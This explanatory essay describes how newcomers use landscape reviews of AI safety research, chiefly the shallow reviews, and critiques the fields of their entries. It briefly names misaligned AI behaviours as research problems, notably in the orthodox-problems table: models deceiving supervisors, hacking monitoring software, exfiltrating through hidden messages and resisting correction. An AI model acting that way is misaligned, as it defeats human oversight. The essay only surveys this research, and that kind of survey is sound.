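# How newcomers use landscape reviews of AI safety agendas to choose research directions

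## What is a landscape review of AI safety research, and who reads it?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Researchers in its young technical branch publish in conference proceedings and preprints, on company blogs, and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Lines of work can start, split and become inactive within a few years. A landscape review lists and briefly describes the research agendas active in the field at a given time, usually with the names of some people behind each one and links to their recent work. Its readers include newcomers: students, career changers and returning researchers who have not yet settled on a direction.

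The main current example is the shallow review of technical AI safety, which Gavin Leech of the research group Arb Research and co-authors have published every year since 2023. They chose the word "shallow" themselves. They are not specialists in most of what they cover, and they spent an hour or two on each entry in the last two editions.

### What counts as a research agenda

A research agenda is a line of work that spans several papers, and often several groups, linked by shared aims, methods or people. Agendas vary widely, as two examples from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) show. One is the circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, a tightly coordinated effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. The other is "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model based on its outputs. Teams at most of the large AI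 companies do this, but nobody leads it, and few of them would consider it an agenda. The previous year's edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), labelled it a non-agenda and had to supply a theory of change for it (the chain of steps by which research is supposed to reduce risk).

One researcher can appear under several agendas, and one agenda can span several organisations. An agenda is therefore different from a team, an employer or a project, though an entry may look like any of these. The 2024 edition calls the agenda "an odd unit" for this reason, and adds that it leaves out exploratory work that has no manifesto yet.

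The boundaries between agendas also change from year to year. In 2024, many entries were named organisations or labs, such as the interpretability group Timaeus or David Krueger's academic lab. For 2025, Arb Research regrouped the field more by type of solution and less by prominent personalities, splitting and merging many agendas. The team tried having a language model derive the categories from the papers, disliked the results, and went back to its own judgement, ending with about 70 agendas. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field up to June 2026, sorts much of the same activity into 18 directions. Both counts can be right because they depend on how the work is grouped. For the same reason, "70 agendas" does not mean 70 places to work, and a change in the count between editions does not measure growth.

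### What a review is not

Newcomers looking for landscape reviews also find several similar kinds of document. A reading list orders texts for someone learning a subject, and even an excellent one may include no work by anyone active today. A job board lists vacancies, so it leaves out agendas whose groups are not currently hiring.

Lists of open problems are easier to confuse with reviews. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) collects the unresolved questions at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. It sorts them by the reason each is still open. In some cases scientists have not reached a consensus, and in others the practices of AI developers conflict with established risk-management frameworks. The paper also identifies who is best placed to tackle each problem, but a newcomer who wants to know how many people are already working on it needs another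 source. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has the same limitation. It is a July 2026 statement of what researchers ought to study, under headings such as risk assessment and the development of trustworthy systems.

Researchers also write statements about their own agendas. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) is one example, the latest in a nearly annual series. Steven Byrnes works on how to make an AI safe if its learning algorithm resembles the human brain's. The post begins with the reason for this work, which is that Byrnes thinks human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm more powerful than today's language models. The reader gets a detailed case from the person who believes it, but no sense of the alternatives, which a review is meant to provide.

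In practice, the category of landscape reviews has no sharp boundary. Arb Research describes its own 2025 review as largely a list of lists, and it puts an earlier edition of the Singapore Consensus under "other reviews and taxonomies". The term is most useful for documents that tell the reader who is currently doing what across the whole field.

### From donors' guides to the shallow reviews

The early surveys were aimed at donors. A writer using the name Larks published a yearly *Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, which reviewed the year's research to help people decide which organisations to fund. The series had stopped by 2023.

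Thomas and Eli (2022), who gave only their first names, wrote *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They complained that no good source explained who was doing what in the field and why, although they listed six earlier overviews, including Larks's. They spent about 75 hours on the document, which opens with a table of 24 approaches and gives each one's problem focus, a one-line summary and a guess at its size. One entry is a single person's summer project, and another covers the alignment teams at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with 20 to 25 people.

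Thomas wrote about 85% of that overview, mostly while still entering the field through SERI MATS, the forerunner of today's MATS fellowship, which places newcomers with established researchers. The overview was openly opinionated. It covered the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to avoid futures containing vast amounts of suffering. Thomas put the chance of the main scenario at below 1% and concluded that the problem was not worth prioritising, while Eli put the chance nearer 5%. The people whose work they summarised had not endorsed any part of the overview, and Thomas and Eli admitted they knew little about the academic research.

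Leech took a different approach in the first shallow review, in 2023, which indexed as many live agendas as Leech could find. It was too long to read through and was meant to be searched. It included an agenda if Leech had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it, and it contained about 200 links. Leech had entered the field five years earlier and reported that the live agendas had changed completely since then, which suggests that an old review is a poor guide for choosing a direction. The first edition had no funding. According to Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*, the foundation granted $5,000 for the update.

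technicalities, Stag and colleagues (2024), the first of these being Leech's forum name, posted the second edition of the *Shallow review of technical AI safety* on 29 December 2024. They started from the previous year's list and set aside agendas with no public output that year. They then collected every post on the Alignment Forum, reviewed the top 100 by votes and novelty, and searched preprints and machine-learning conferences for work that the forums had missed. About an hour went into each entry, and the links grew to roughly 300. The inclusion criterion, in the authors' word, was "vibes": whether a piece of work seemed relevant to them. That is at least candid, and it means that a missing agenda may reflect nothing more than the editors' taste or luck. Readers could push back in the comments. Byrnes did so after finding that an agenda from the 2023 edition had dropped out, and the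 authors restored it.

Unlike Thomas and Eli's review, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* does not rate the work it lists. It links to critics where any could be found, and warns that activity is not the same as progress. One commenter had advised against doing the review at all, arguing that its length alone would mislead people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress.

The 2025 edition, from 17 December of that year, is far larger. It covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, and the method was closer to a systematic search:

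- The team gathered every arXiv preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, the year's forum posts, and links from several newsletters.
- Language models made a first, cautious cut and a provisional sorting into agendas. The editors then went through what remained by hand.
- Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft of about 80 pages, and after editing the team asked 50 technical researchers for a quick check of the parts they knew best.

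The review includes about 700 of the more than 2,000 papers, organisations and posts in the raw collection, and has around 800 links. It lists agendas with no public output that year at the bottom and puts inactive ones in a section called the graveyard. Arb Research says the number of links rose from 300 because its team looked harder and the field grew. The harder search probably contributed more, since the same authors estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year.

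The time per entry doubled to about two hours, which is still very little. With 800 links across 70 agendas, each entry has about eleven links, which leaves roughly ten minutes per link, including the writing. The team describes the work as skimming papers and staring at long lists. Ten minutes is enough to establish what a paper is about and who wrote it, but not to judge whether the result holds up, and the team does not claim otherwise. By the same rough arithmetic, Thomas and Eli spent about three hours on each of their 24 approaches, so the newer review covers more agendas but not in more depth.

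### The newest edition

No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, so someone choosing a direction from the latest review, the 2025 edition, sees the field as it stood a year ago. The 2024 and 2025 editions both came out in the second half of December, so a fourth could still follow on the usual schedule. Leech, commenting on the 2025 review as technicalities, said the team was thinking of making it "real-time rather than annual", but no continuously updated version has come out. The authors have also said that the field will at some point outgrow a list compiled by hand.

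Newer tools fill part of the gap. *The Guardrail* is a website that collects new preprints every day, filters them with a language model and ranks ten papers a week by significance and novelty. It is a good way to keep up with papers, but it does not group them into agendas or give the case for and against each agenda, so newcomers would have to do that themselves.

*A genealogy of AI safety* is more a companion to the shallow review than a replacement for it. It traces how research directions begin and fade, using a log of 323 events from 2005 to mid-2026, such as foundings, grants and publications. It finds that directions that go quiet have more often merged into something else than died, which is useful to know when reading a graveyard section. For example, the last logged event for reward modelling, in which researchers train a model to stand in for human judgements, dates from 2017.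 The work continued as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way of training language models.

### Intended readers, and the routes they take

The 2024 edition was meant to help new researchers "orient" and learn some of their options, along with the standing criticisms of each. It was also meant to show policy people whom to ask for real information, and funders what already had money and how much, though this last aim proved hard to meet. A year later, new researchers are the only group still named. The other aims are for anyone who wants to look something up or find the right person to talk to, and the team has stopped compiling public funding figures. The genre began as a guide for donors, and its main series now addresses people looking for something to work on. This describes the intended readers, which is weaker than evidence about who actually reads the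 reviews.

Those people come into the field by four main routes, and many combine them. Some study on their own, with help from guides such as AISafety.com's self-study page, which is linked from *Methodology*, the shallow review's methods page. Some take a course, where the organisers have already chosen the topics. Others win a place on a mentored fellowship such as MATS, which lasts about three months. And some begin a doctorate in a group that works on safety. In 2022, Thomas and Eli found seven students with David Krueger, and nine doctoral students plus postdocs with Jacob Steinhardt. A commenter on the 2025 review also listed eight ways in that do not depend on an admissions decision, including the research organisations Apart Research and EleutherAI. The route affects how people choose an agenda. Someone studying alone can pick a topic straight from the list and drop it after a fortnight,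 while an applicant for a fellowship or doctorate chooses a mentor or supervisor, takes on much of that person's agenda, and may be committed to it for months or years.

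## What do newcomers and career advisers say they use the reviews for?

Few people have publicly described how they used a landscape review. Most first-hand reports are comments under the three editions of the shallow review, and career advisers add some recommendations. Most of these readers used the review to orient themselves or catch up. Some return to it as a reference or share it with others. None of them says that an entry led them to choose one agenda over another.

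### Getting oriented and catching up

The clearest report from someone choosing a direction comes from a reader who commented in 2023 on the first edition, Gavin Leech's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*. The reader found the review especially useful because they had been "out" of alignment for six months and wanted to set up a new research agenda. Someone ready to set up an agenda after only six months away already knows the field fairly well, so this reader probably needed an update more than an introduction. In the two-sentence comment, the reader doesn't mention which entries helped or what they went on to do.

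Another reader of the same edition valued it for understanding where effort was going and for thinking about which gaps deserved more effort. This is closer to choosing a direction, since a reader could choose to work on one of those gaps. But an apparent gap could also be work that Leech had not heard of.

A commenter on the 2025 edition said that the review helps them understand the layout of the field a bit better each year, which seems plausible for a document of this kind.

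The most enthusiastic comment, on the 2024 edition, is partly about a different document, a map of AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI). The commenter had found the map "invaluable" when it came out the previous March, and had since moved into technical alignment. They called it "your" map, which credits it to the review's authors, but didn't give its title or say which of the five made it. They also didn't say that the map prompted the move. It may have helped them rule governance out, or it may have had nothing to do with the decision. The same commenter praised the 2024 review for putting the whole field in one place and thought it left out almost nothing, then asked the authors to add the commenter's own unfunded project.

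### Looking things up

Leech wrote the first edition for people with a specific question, such as what had happened to an exciting idea from a conference, who else was working on a new insight, or roughly how many people worked on a topic. At least one reader uses it this way, returning to the 2023 edition for a reminder of which agendas different organisations are pursuing.

Searching a review works only if the reader and the editor use the same terms. One 2023 commenter was surprised to find no mention of iterated amplification, a proposal for building up trustworthy supervision of powerful AI in steps, starting from a weak AI that is already aligned. Leech had listed it under its initials, IDA, and offered to spell them out. He added that people now mostly use other names for this work, which led to a dispute over whether those names mean the same thing. The commenter knew enough to ask,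 but a newcomer who had heard the phrase in a talk might have searched, found nothing, and concluded that nobody had pursued the idea.

In another case, the comments show what readers did after following a link. In the part on corrigibility (AI systems accepting correction and shutdown), Leech pointed to "Holtman's neglected result". One reader thought it sounded exciting, found a 35-page paper, and asked whether anyone had a technical summary. Another spent an hour or two on the paper's construction, posted an explanation in simpler notation, and concluded that the paper does not solve corrigibility. Holtman replied, accepting some points, disputing others, and recommending later papers with more accessible mathematics.

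People acted on what they found in the review, which is better evidence that they used it than a thank-you would be. The review led them to the paper, but they learned how valuable the paper was from a stranger, who spent about as much time on that one link as the editors of later editions spent on a whole entry.

### Finding people and referring others

When a commenter asked Leech to name more researchers in one entry, Leech added them but explained that the names were there to help readers orient themselves, not to honour anyone. Researchers on the list seem to expect readers to look them up. The person behind the group listed as "Altair agent foundations" in the 2024 edition asked the authors to use its new name, Dovetail research, in case people searched for it later that year.

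None of the commenters describes writing to a researcher whose name they found in a review. This use could still be common, since someone who sends such an email has little reason to mention it in a comment thread.

Referrals are easier to document. One commenter on the 2024 edition had pointed "a number of people" to the previous one, and welcomed an update because the field was changing so quickly. The commenter had just asked about an entry in the graveyard, wondering whether OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team or only dropped the name. The authors replied that they thought relevant work was continuing in another OpenAI group. The commenter therefore read the entries critically, but the people they referred may not have been able to. Someone from MATS also called the 2023 list great for planning the programme's summer 2024 round, so a review may influence newcomers who never open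 it.

### Who writes the comments

Many of the comments come from people already in the field, and a good share of those come from researchers correcting their own entries. A member of one theory group told Leech that it had about two full-time employees and another major contributor, where the review had put three to six. Another researcher was puzzled to see $68,000 of funding next to their project, having just received a rejection from the funder. (The funder wrote about a week later to say that a grant was coming after all.)

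Only an insider could easily have caught either error. A newcomer who believed the figures would have had nothing to report. Someone who spends a month on an agenda because its entry made it sound more active than it was may never trace the problem back to the review, and is unlikely to return to the comments if they do. A lack of complaints from misled readers is therefore weak evidence that few readers were misled.

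The praise is similarly weak evidence, because people who found a review useless mostly close the page, while those who liked it sometimes say so. Many of those who do comment write soon after publication, before they could have acted on what they read. To show that a review changed a decision, a reader would have to say what they had planned, what they read, and what they did instead. The returning researcher of 2023 says what they wanted from the review but not what they did afterward, and the reader of the governance map reports an outcome without saying what caused it. Comments like these show that some people use the reviews in these ways, but not how many do or whether anyone chose better as a result.

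Readers' requests may be more informative than their thanks. Some wanted an easier way to compare agendas, which is laborious with a long index. One commenter in 2023 asked for an opinionated survey covering the whole field from one point of view and stating the assumptions each agenda depends on. Another had written opinionated assessments of other people's agendas about three times, each taking roughly 100 hours just to state the disagreement clearly. Under the 2024 edition, a reader who found the survey really helpful still wanted a one-screen summary, perhaps a table arranged by alignment problem.

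### What advisers recommend the review for

Career advisers see more newcomers than most commenters do, and some of their advice is public. In July 2025, advisers from four careers organisations took questions in *AMA: Ask Career Advisors Anything* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. A computer science undergraduate, addressed in the replies as Stormo, asked how deeply a newcomer needs to know mathematics, machine learning and programming to contribute to a safety project, and which resources would suit a largely self-directed learner.

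Matt Beard of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours "highly" recommended the shallow review to Stormo, both for a broad overview and as a way to see which agendas were exciting and matched Stormo's potential skills. Small projects on evenings and weekends could also help with the latter. Stormo had not asked which agenda to pick, but the answer makes sense because different subfields need different skills. Excitement and fit also depend mostly on the reader, and a short summary may be enough for a first guess at them. Beard did not suggest using the review to judge whether an agenda was working or needed more people, which would be much harder.

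The 2024 edition's page lists three comments in this thread that link to it, though only Beard's gives its title. The other two probably use less specific phrases as the link text. For example, one adviser told a recent physics graduate to take an introductory course and then read about "various agendas", skills, fellowships and organisations.

Elsewhere in the thread, advisers treated knowledge of existing agendas as a way to test and explain a choice the newcomer had already made:

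- A student who was finishing a computer science degree already had research ideas and was keeping a public study journal. The adviser asked whether any existing agenda resembled those ideas, whether the student had talked to the people behind it, and whether the student could explain why popular agendas were unlikely to work.
- An applicant for a career-transition grant heard that funders find it useful to know which agendas and theories of change an applicant believes in, and why.

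Neither adviser named the review in these answers, but it is an obvious place to start on both tasks.

Advice threads record what people recommend but seldom what happens afterwards. Stormo, for example, did not reply. Beard referred a software developer with an interest in politics to a list of safety resources, and the developer replied that social networks were more interesting for now because their effects were already significant, while AI seemed more speculative.

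In *Asking for AI Safety Career Advice*, a LessWrong thread from May 2025, the review has a narrower role, as a supplement for someone who already has the basics. An undergraduate in cognitive science, interested in both governance and technical work, asked for pointers. The advice was to begin with an introductory curriculum, preferably an older one that paid more attention to existential risk, and then to catch up on recent research. For the recent research, the student could read "this overview post", which was the 2024 edition, along with Anthropic's suggestions on what to study and the interests of mentors at MATS and SPAR, another mentored research programme. Unlike a list of agendas, the mentors' interests indicate which topics a student could apply to work on.

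80,000 Hours makes the broadest recommendation in *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), a list of 67 resources. The shallow review is second of eight under "Overviews", after the website AISafety.com. The organisation consulted its advisers to highlight the resources they most commonly recommend. Another version of the list, *Technical AI safety upskilling resources*, is intended for people with enthusiasm and a related skill set who need concrete ideas for entering the field.

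The resource list should carry more weight than a single forum reply because it draws on a whole advising team, but the two are not independent, since Beard told Stormo that the list was Beard's own work. The list also doesn't give figures for how often advisers recommend each item, and the review's second place on it may not be meaningful. It is fair to conclude that advisers at one influential organisation regularly send newcomers to the review, but this evidence doesn't show how many of those newcomers read it or get beyond the first few entries.

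### What newcomers say they read

Several people who asked the advisers questions in the *AMA* volunteered what they had already read or studied. The grant applicant had read the books *Human Compatible* and *Superintelligence*, completed an introductory safety course on their own, and nearly finished the material from ARENA, a more technical course. A philosophy graduate and a human rights worker had each taken a course in AI governance. A mid-career policy worker relied on books and podcasts.

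None of the four mentioned a landscape review. This is only weak evidence, because nobody had asked them for a full reading list. Three of them were also heading for governance or policy, which the shallow review leaves out, so they had little reason to mention it.

The thread's closest example of someone choosing from a list is unrelated to AI. A third-year philosophy and sociology student who was considering a doctorate had browsed many lists of thesis topics and picked out the one that seemed most exciting. An adviser recommended that the student test their fit for research before committing to a doctorate. If newcomers to AI safety read the shallow review in the same way, they may narrow their options largely by excitement before they have tried any of the work. Excitement is also the first of the two criteria that Beard suggested to Stormo.

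Other career changers give more credit to people than to documents. One wrote in *Career lessons from twelve years of jumping around* that they had read extensively about AI but "only made real progress" after starting to talk to people. A data scientist one month into a move to safety research wrote in *An Outsider's Roadmap into AI Safety Research (2025)* that they had relied on advice from experts and the community. Such advice can include a link to a review, as it did for Stormo, so a newcomer who credits a conversation may also have been helped by a review.

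None of these accounts comes from a survey, so we can't tell from them what share of newcomers ever open a review. To find out, a survey would have to start before people choose a mentor or a project. It would ask what they had read and which agendas they were considering, then ask some months later what they had chosen and why. Surveying only a programme's alumni would miss rejected applicants and people who studied alone.

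## What can an entry in a review tell someone choosing a project?

Each agenda in the shallow review has a short entry with about ten fields. It opens with a summary and a theory of change, followed by the editors' classifications, some names, an estimated headcount in full-time equivalents (FTEs, which adjust for part-time work), outputs, critiques and funders. Readers can check some of these against the linked papers. Others are the editors' guesses, and the entry doesn't mark which fields are guesses.

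Two entries from the 2025 edition are good examples. Weak-to-strong generalization uses weaker AI models to supervise stronger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Pragmatic interpretability applies lightweight tools for reading or adjusting a model's internals to specific safety problems, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. The comparison below draws on Arb Research's post and two pages from the review's website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) and *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025).

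| Field | Weak-to-strong generalization | Pragmatic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | Find better ways to supervise stronger models than human feedback, track where they fail as models improve, and so keep stronger models aligned | Apply interpretability skills to concrete problems and quickly build tools for monitoring and control |
| General approach | Engineering | Cognitive |
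| Target case | Average case | None given |
| Orthodox problems | Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | Superintelligence can fool human supervisors; goals misgeneralize out of distribution |
| Names | 3 | 10 |
| Estimated FTEs | 2–20 | 30–60 |
| Outputs | 4 | 3 |
| Critiques | 2 | None given |
| Funders | "Lab funders, Eleuther funders" | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, various academic groups |

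### Summary and theory of change

An entry's summary, usually a sentence or two written by the review's editors, helps a newcomer decide whether to read on, but it can make an agenda look more separate than it is. Pragmatic interpretability, for example, uses probes, which detect a concept in a model's internal activity, and steering, which changes that activity to alter behaviour. Both tools also appear under other agendas, such as "monitoring concepts" and "activation engineering". Pragmatic interpretability differs mostly in how its researchers choose problems, so someone who just wants to learn probing has several entries to look at.

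The theory of change explains why the work would reduce risk. For weak-to-strong generalization, that explanation depends mostly on its last step. Researchers can measure where weak supervision breaks down, but they still need some way to keep a strong model aligned past that point. The pragmatic entry describes a hope for tools with "immediate, measurable impact" on problems such as detecting hidden goals, and a reader would have to check the papers to see how far that hope has been met.

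Researchers may not themselves hold the theory of change given in their entry. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* marks the one for iterative alignment as "imputed", meaning the editors supplied it. The 2025 theory for this agenda is a long list of assumptions, for example that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website repeats the list under several narrower agendas, including *Inoculation prompting* (2025) and *Inference-time* (2025), which covers steering.

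The listed assumptions fit inoculation prompting badly. Researchers using this technique ask a model to misbehave mildly during training because they worry that misbehaviour it learns there will otherwise spread. One of the listed assumptions is that training for wanted behaviour will also prevent unwanted behaviour. A newcomer who rejects that assumption could still have good reason to work on the technique. Some entries, such as the one on Steven Byrnes's work, link to a statement by the researchers themselves, which is a much better guide to what they believe.

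### Approach and target case

The next two fields come from a grid in Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (2024). Its rows are three approaches: engineering, the science of how models behave, and the science of what happens inside them. Its columns are average-case, pessimistic-case and worst-case research. For example, Ngo puts AI control under worst-case research on behaviour. AI control looks for ways to get useful work out of models that may be trying to subvert safety measures. Arb Research adds a fourth approach, maths and philosophy.

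The approach field gives a rough idea of the daily work. "Engineering" means repeatedly adjusting a system based on its outputs, while "cognitive" means studying the algorithms inside it. Most cognitive work involves analysing neural networks, though a cognitive science student could easily take the label to mean that their degree is the right preparation.

The target case is easier to misread because the editors changed what it measures. Ngo's columns concern the kind of behaviour that research addresses: a model's typical performance or its rare, worst failures. Arb Research uses them for how hard alignment turns out to be:

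- In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, and dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment.
- In the worst case, AIs commonly seek power, deceive people without having practised, and coordinate in strange ways.
- The pessimistic case lies somewhere between.

Entries on the website use Ngo's label "average case" for the easiest of the three cases. A reader who takes "average" to mean the most likely case or the middle one will misjudge what the agenda assumes.

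The labels can be very misleading, as they are for weak-to-strong generalization. The editors label it "engineering" and "average case". In Ngo's grid, that cell contains scaling, which means making models larger, and Ngo uses it to define capabilities research, the opposite of alignment research. But weak-to-strong generalization is closely related to scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks that people struggle to check, which Ngo places in the middle of the grid. The odd placement probably comes from the editors' reuse of the labels, so it would be a poor reason to reject the agenda.

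The labels also change between editions. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, went from pessimistic in 2024 to average in 2025. Causal abstraction, which checks whether a network implements a given algorithm, went from pessimistic to worst-case. Researchers sometimes disagree with the labels given to their work. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, Alex Altair wrote that the target case for Altair's group was "definitely not worst-case, more like pessimistic-case". The 2025 edition lists Altair under agent foundations, a broader theoretical agenda that it labels worst-case.

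The editors call these classifications their best guess, and Ngo calls the placement of subfields "inherently subjective". A newcomer with firm views on how hard alignment will be can use the classifications to find agendas worth a closer look, but should ask the researchers what they assume.

### The orthodox problems

For many entries, the editors also guess which of 13 problems the agenda would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from David Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). Several concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and three mention a "pivotal process", a course of action that would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the number of agendas matched to each problem.

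| Problem | What it means | Agendas |
|---|---|---|
| Goals misgeneralize out of distribution | A goal learned in training leads to unintended behaviour in new situations | 29 |
| Superintelligence can fool human supervisors | An AI deceives or manipulates the people checking it | 26 |
| Value is fragile and hard to specify | Small errors in describing what people want could be catastrophic | 24 |
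| Superintelligence can hack software supervisors | An AI exploits flaws in the programs that monitor it | 13 |
| Instrumental convergence | AIs with very different goals all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources | 8 |
| A boxed AGI might exfiltrate itself | A confined AI escapes, for example through hidden messages | 8 |
| Corrigibility is anti-natural | An AI pursuing a goal has reason to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
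| Fair, sane pivotal processes | The way people prevent catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligent value handshake | People may be unable to negotiate over values with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds/goals are not necessarily safe | People can do great harm, so an AI like them could too | 3 |
| Someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first | Competition leads someone to release an unsafe system early | 3 |
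| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | An AI able to prevent catastrophe may itself be dangerous | 1 |
| Pivotal processes likely require incomprehensibly complex plans | People may be unable to check a plan that would work | 0 |

The problems listed in an entry are useful to someone who already cares about one of them and wants to know where to look. They are less useful for telling agendas apart, since the three most common problems account for 79 of the 128 assignments. The pragmatic interpretability entry, for example, lists the two most common problems.

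It is risky for a newcomer to treat a low count as a gap to fill, as the zero at the bottom shows. Dalrymple wrote the list to explain how one research programme, Safeguarded AI, would solve all 13 problems. For the last one, people would check a specification of what the plan must achieve, and formal verification would establish that the plan meets it. The shallow review covers this programme under "Guaranteed-Safe AI" but doesn't assign the last problem to it. The zero therefore reflects the editors' decision, and people have worked on the problem. High counts don't measure effort either, because an agenda with three people adds as much to a count as one with a hundred.

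The list of problems also reflects one school of thought. The website calls the problems "noncanonical", and the 2024 edition noted under iterative alignment that the agenda "implicitly questions this framing". An agenda listed with few of these problems may start from a different view of the danger.

### Names

Newcomers will probably use the names in an entry to find out whose work to read and whom they could ask for help. The ten names in the pragmatic interpretability entry include interpretability researchers such as Neel Nanda, Sam Marks and Been Kim, but also Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness. Neither Amodei nor Chalmers is a realistic supervisor for a newcomer's first interpretability project.

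These two probably got onto the list by accident. Arb Research's review has another entry, "other interpretability", for work that fits nowhere else, and it lists the same ten names in the same order. Its outputs include an essay by Amodei on the urgency of interpretability and a paper by Chalmers. The team may have copied one list into both entries while reorganising the agendas. Of the ten, only Kim, Nanda and Marks wrote or co-wrote any of the three outputs under pragmatic interpretability.

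The outputs' author lists, which the website gives in full, are a better place to look. They contain 47 people for pragmatic interpretability and 21 for weak-to-strong generalization. The weak-to-strong generalization entry lists only three names. Two of them, Joshua Engels and David D. Baek, wrote one of the four papers with two colleagues. The third, Nora Belrose, wrote none of the four, and the entry lists nobody from the other three papers. Less senior authors may also have more time to answer a stranger's questions.

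Even an author may have moved on to other work. Engels also co-wrote *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the first output in the other entry, so someone hoping to work with Engels on weak-to-strong generalization should first check whether Engels still works on it.

### Headcounts

The FTE estimate is meant to show how many people work on an agenda. The editors describe in detail how they found papers, but not how they arrived at these numbers. Many of the ranges are wide, such as 5–50 for control and 10–100 for monitoring models' written reasoning. The 2024 edition listed 1–10 for Altair's group, and Altair put the true figure at 2.

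The ranges for the two example entries don't overlap. If both are right, pragmatic interpretability is between 1.5 and 30 times as large as weak-to-strong generalization. But "other interpretability" has the same names and the same estimate of 30–60 as pragmatic interpretability, so the editors may have counted one group of people twice. Adding up the estimates to get the size of the field would include any such double counting.

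Comparing FTE counts between years can also be misleading. The 2024 edition listed more than 1,000 FTEs for iterative alignment, and the 2025 edition listed more than 500 "in some sense". Both figures are lower bounds, so the actual number may have grown.

If the estimate of 30–60 people is accurate, one newcomer might conclude that the agenda is crowded, so the easy problems may be gone and one more person may add little. Another might take it as an endorsement, since dozens of researchers who know the field have chosen this agenda. To decide between these interpretations, they would need to know how many good problems remain and why people joined, which the estimate doesn't include. If a large employer moved a whole team onto the agenda, for instance, 30 people would reflect only a few independent judgements. A small number is also ambiguous, since an agenda with five people could be neglected,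 new or unpromising.

Headcounts also affect the search for a supervisor, because a larger agenda has more people who could take on a student. The estimates in the 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, were sometimes more useful for this purpose. One entry on evaluating models gave a headcount of 13 at the Alignment Research Center and about 50 elsewhere, so an applicant knew where to find at least some of them.

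### Outputs

The outputs field links to recent papers and posts, so it shows what finished work looks like. The numbers say little about progress. Sparse coding has 44 outputs, and one of its listed critiques is Google DeepMind's announcement that it was giving such work lower priority. The field's own label is "some outputs", and where a paper ends up depends on how the editors sorted it:

- A paper titled *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-capabilities* appears under "black-box make-AI-solve-it", and not under weak-to-strong generalization.
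- Marks's *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* sounds ideal for a newcomer to pragmatic interpretability, but it is under "other interpretability".

Dividing outputs by FTEs does not show that weak-to-strong researchers are more productive. Searching the whole review for a keyword shows more of the work on a topic than reading one entry. It also helps to open the links, because one entry first went online with titles of papers that did not exist.

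The author list also gives a rough idea of a project's scale. The paper on using debate to improve weak-to-strong generalization has three authors, while the pragmatic interpretability paper on auditing models for hidden objectives has 35. Someone working alone is more likely to manage a project like the first, although a small team may still have had a lot of computing power.

### Critiques

This field should show what informed people think is wrong with the agenda, which is one of the most valuable things a newcomer can ask. One of the two critiques of weak-to-strong generalization concerns strong models deceiving the weak models that supervise them. It directly addresses the doubtful last step in the theory of change, and testing when such deception happens could be a project.

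The pragmatic interpretability entry lists no critiques, and several entries in the 2024 edition are marked "not found" or "none found". A lack of listed critiques doesn't mean that an agenda has survived criticism. According to *Methodology*, the team looked for critiques through links between forum posts, Google Scholar citations and manual searches, and mostly left out criticism on social networks. The team describes its coverage as "likely severely lacking" and says that technical critiques are somewhat rare anyway. People seldom write a careful rebuttal of an agenda with four researchers, and those who think it hopeless may just ignore it. Critics have also had little time to respond to a new agenda. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was only a few weeks old when the review came out.

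The causal abstraction entry, for example, listed no critiques in the 2024 edition, even though the general interpretability entry on the same page listed seven. The 2025 entry had two, both aimed at interpretability more broadly and both also listed under reverse engineering. Objections to a whole approach can apply to every agenda within it, so a reader should check the broader and neighbouring entries too.

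The review lists some papers as an output in one entry and a critique in another. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is an output of pragmatic interpretability and a critique of reverse engineering. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* is an output of weak-to-strong generalization and a critique in the next entry, on AIs supervising the improvement of other AIs. A paper that finds a weakness in a method can be a normal contribution to research on that method.

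### Funders

The funders field suggests who might pay for the work, but a listed funder may be an employer or a grantmaker. Google DeepMind and Anthropic appear for pragmatic interpretability largely because they employ people to do it, which helps someone who can get a job there. Someone who needs a grant can look for organisations such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and appears under some other agendas. One of the two descriptions for weak-to-strong generalization, "Lab funders", doesn't identify an organisation to contact.

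Past funding also doesn't guarantee more. The 2024 edition listed publicly announced amounts, such as $74,000 for Simplex, a small interpretability group, and about $2.6 million for EleutherAI's interpretability work. The 2025 edition lacks such figures, so its readers can't tell whether a grant was a token amount or a group's main source of income.

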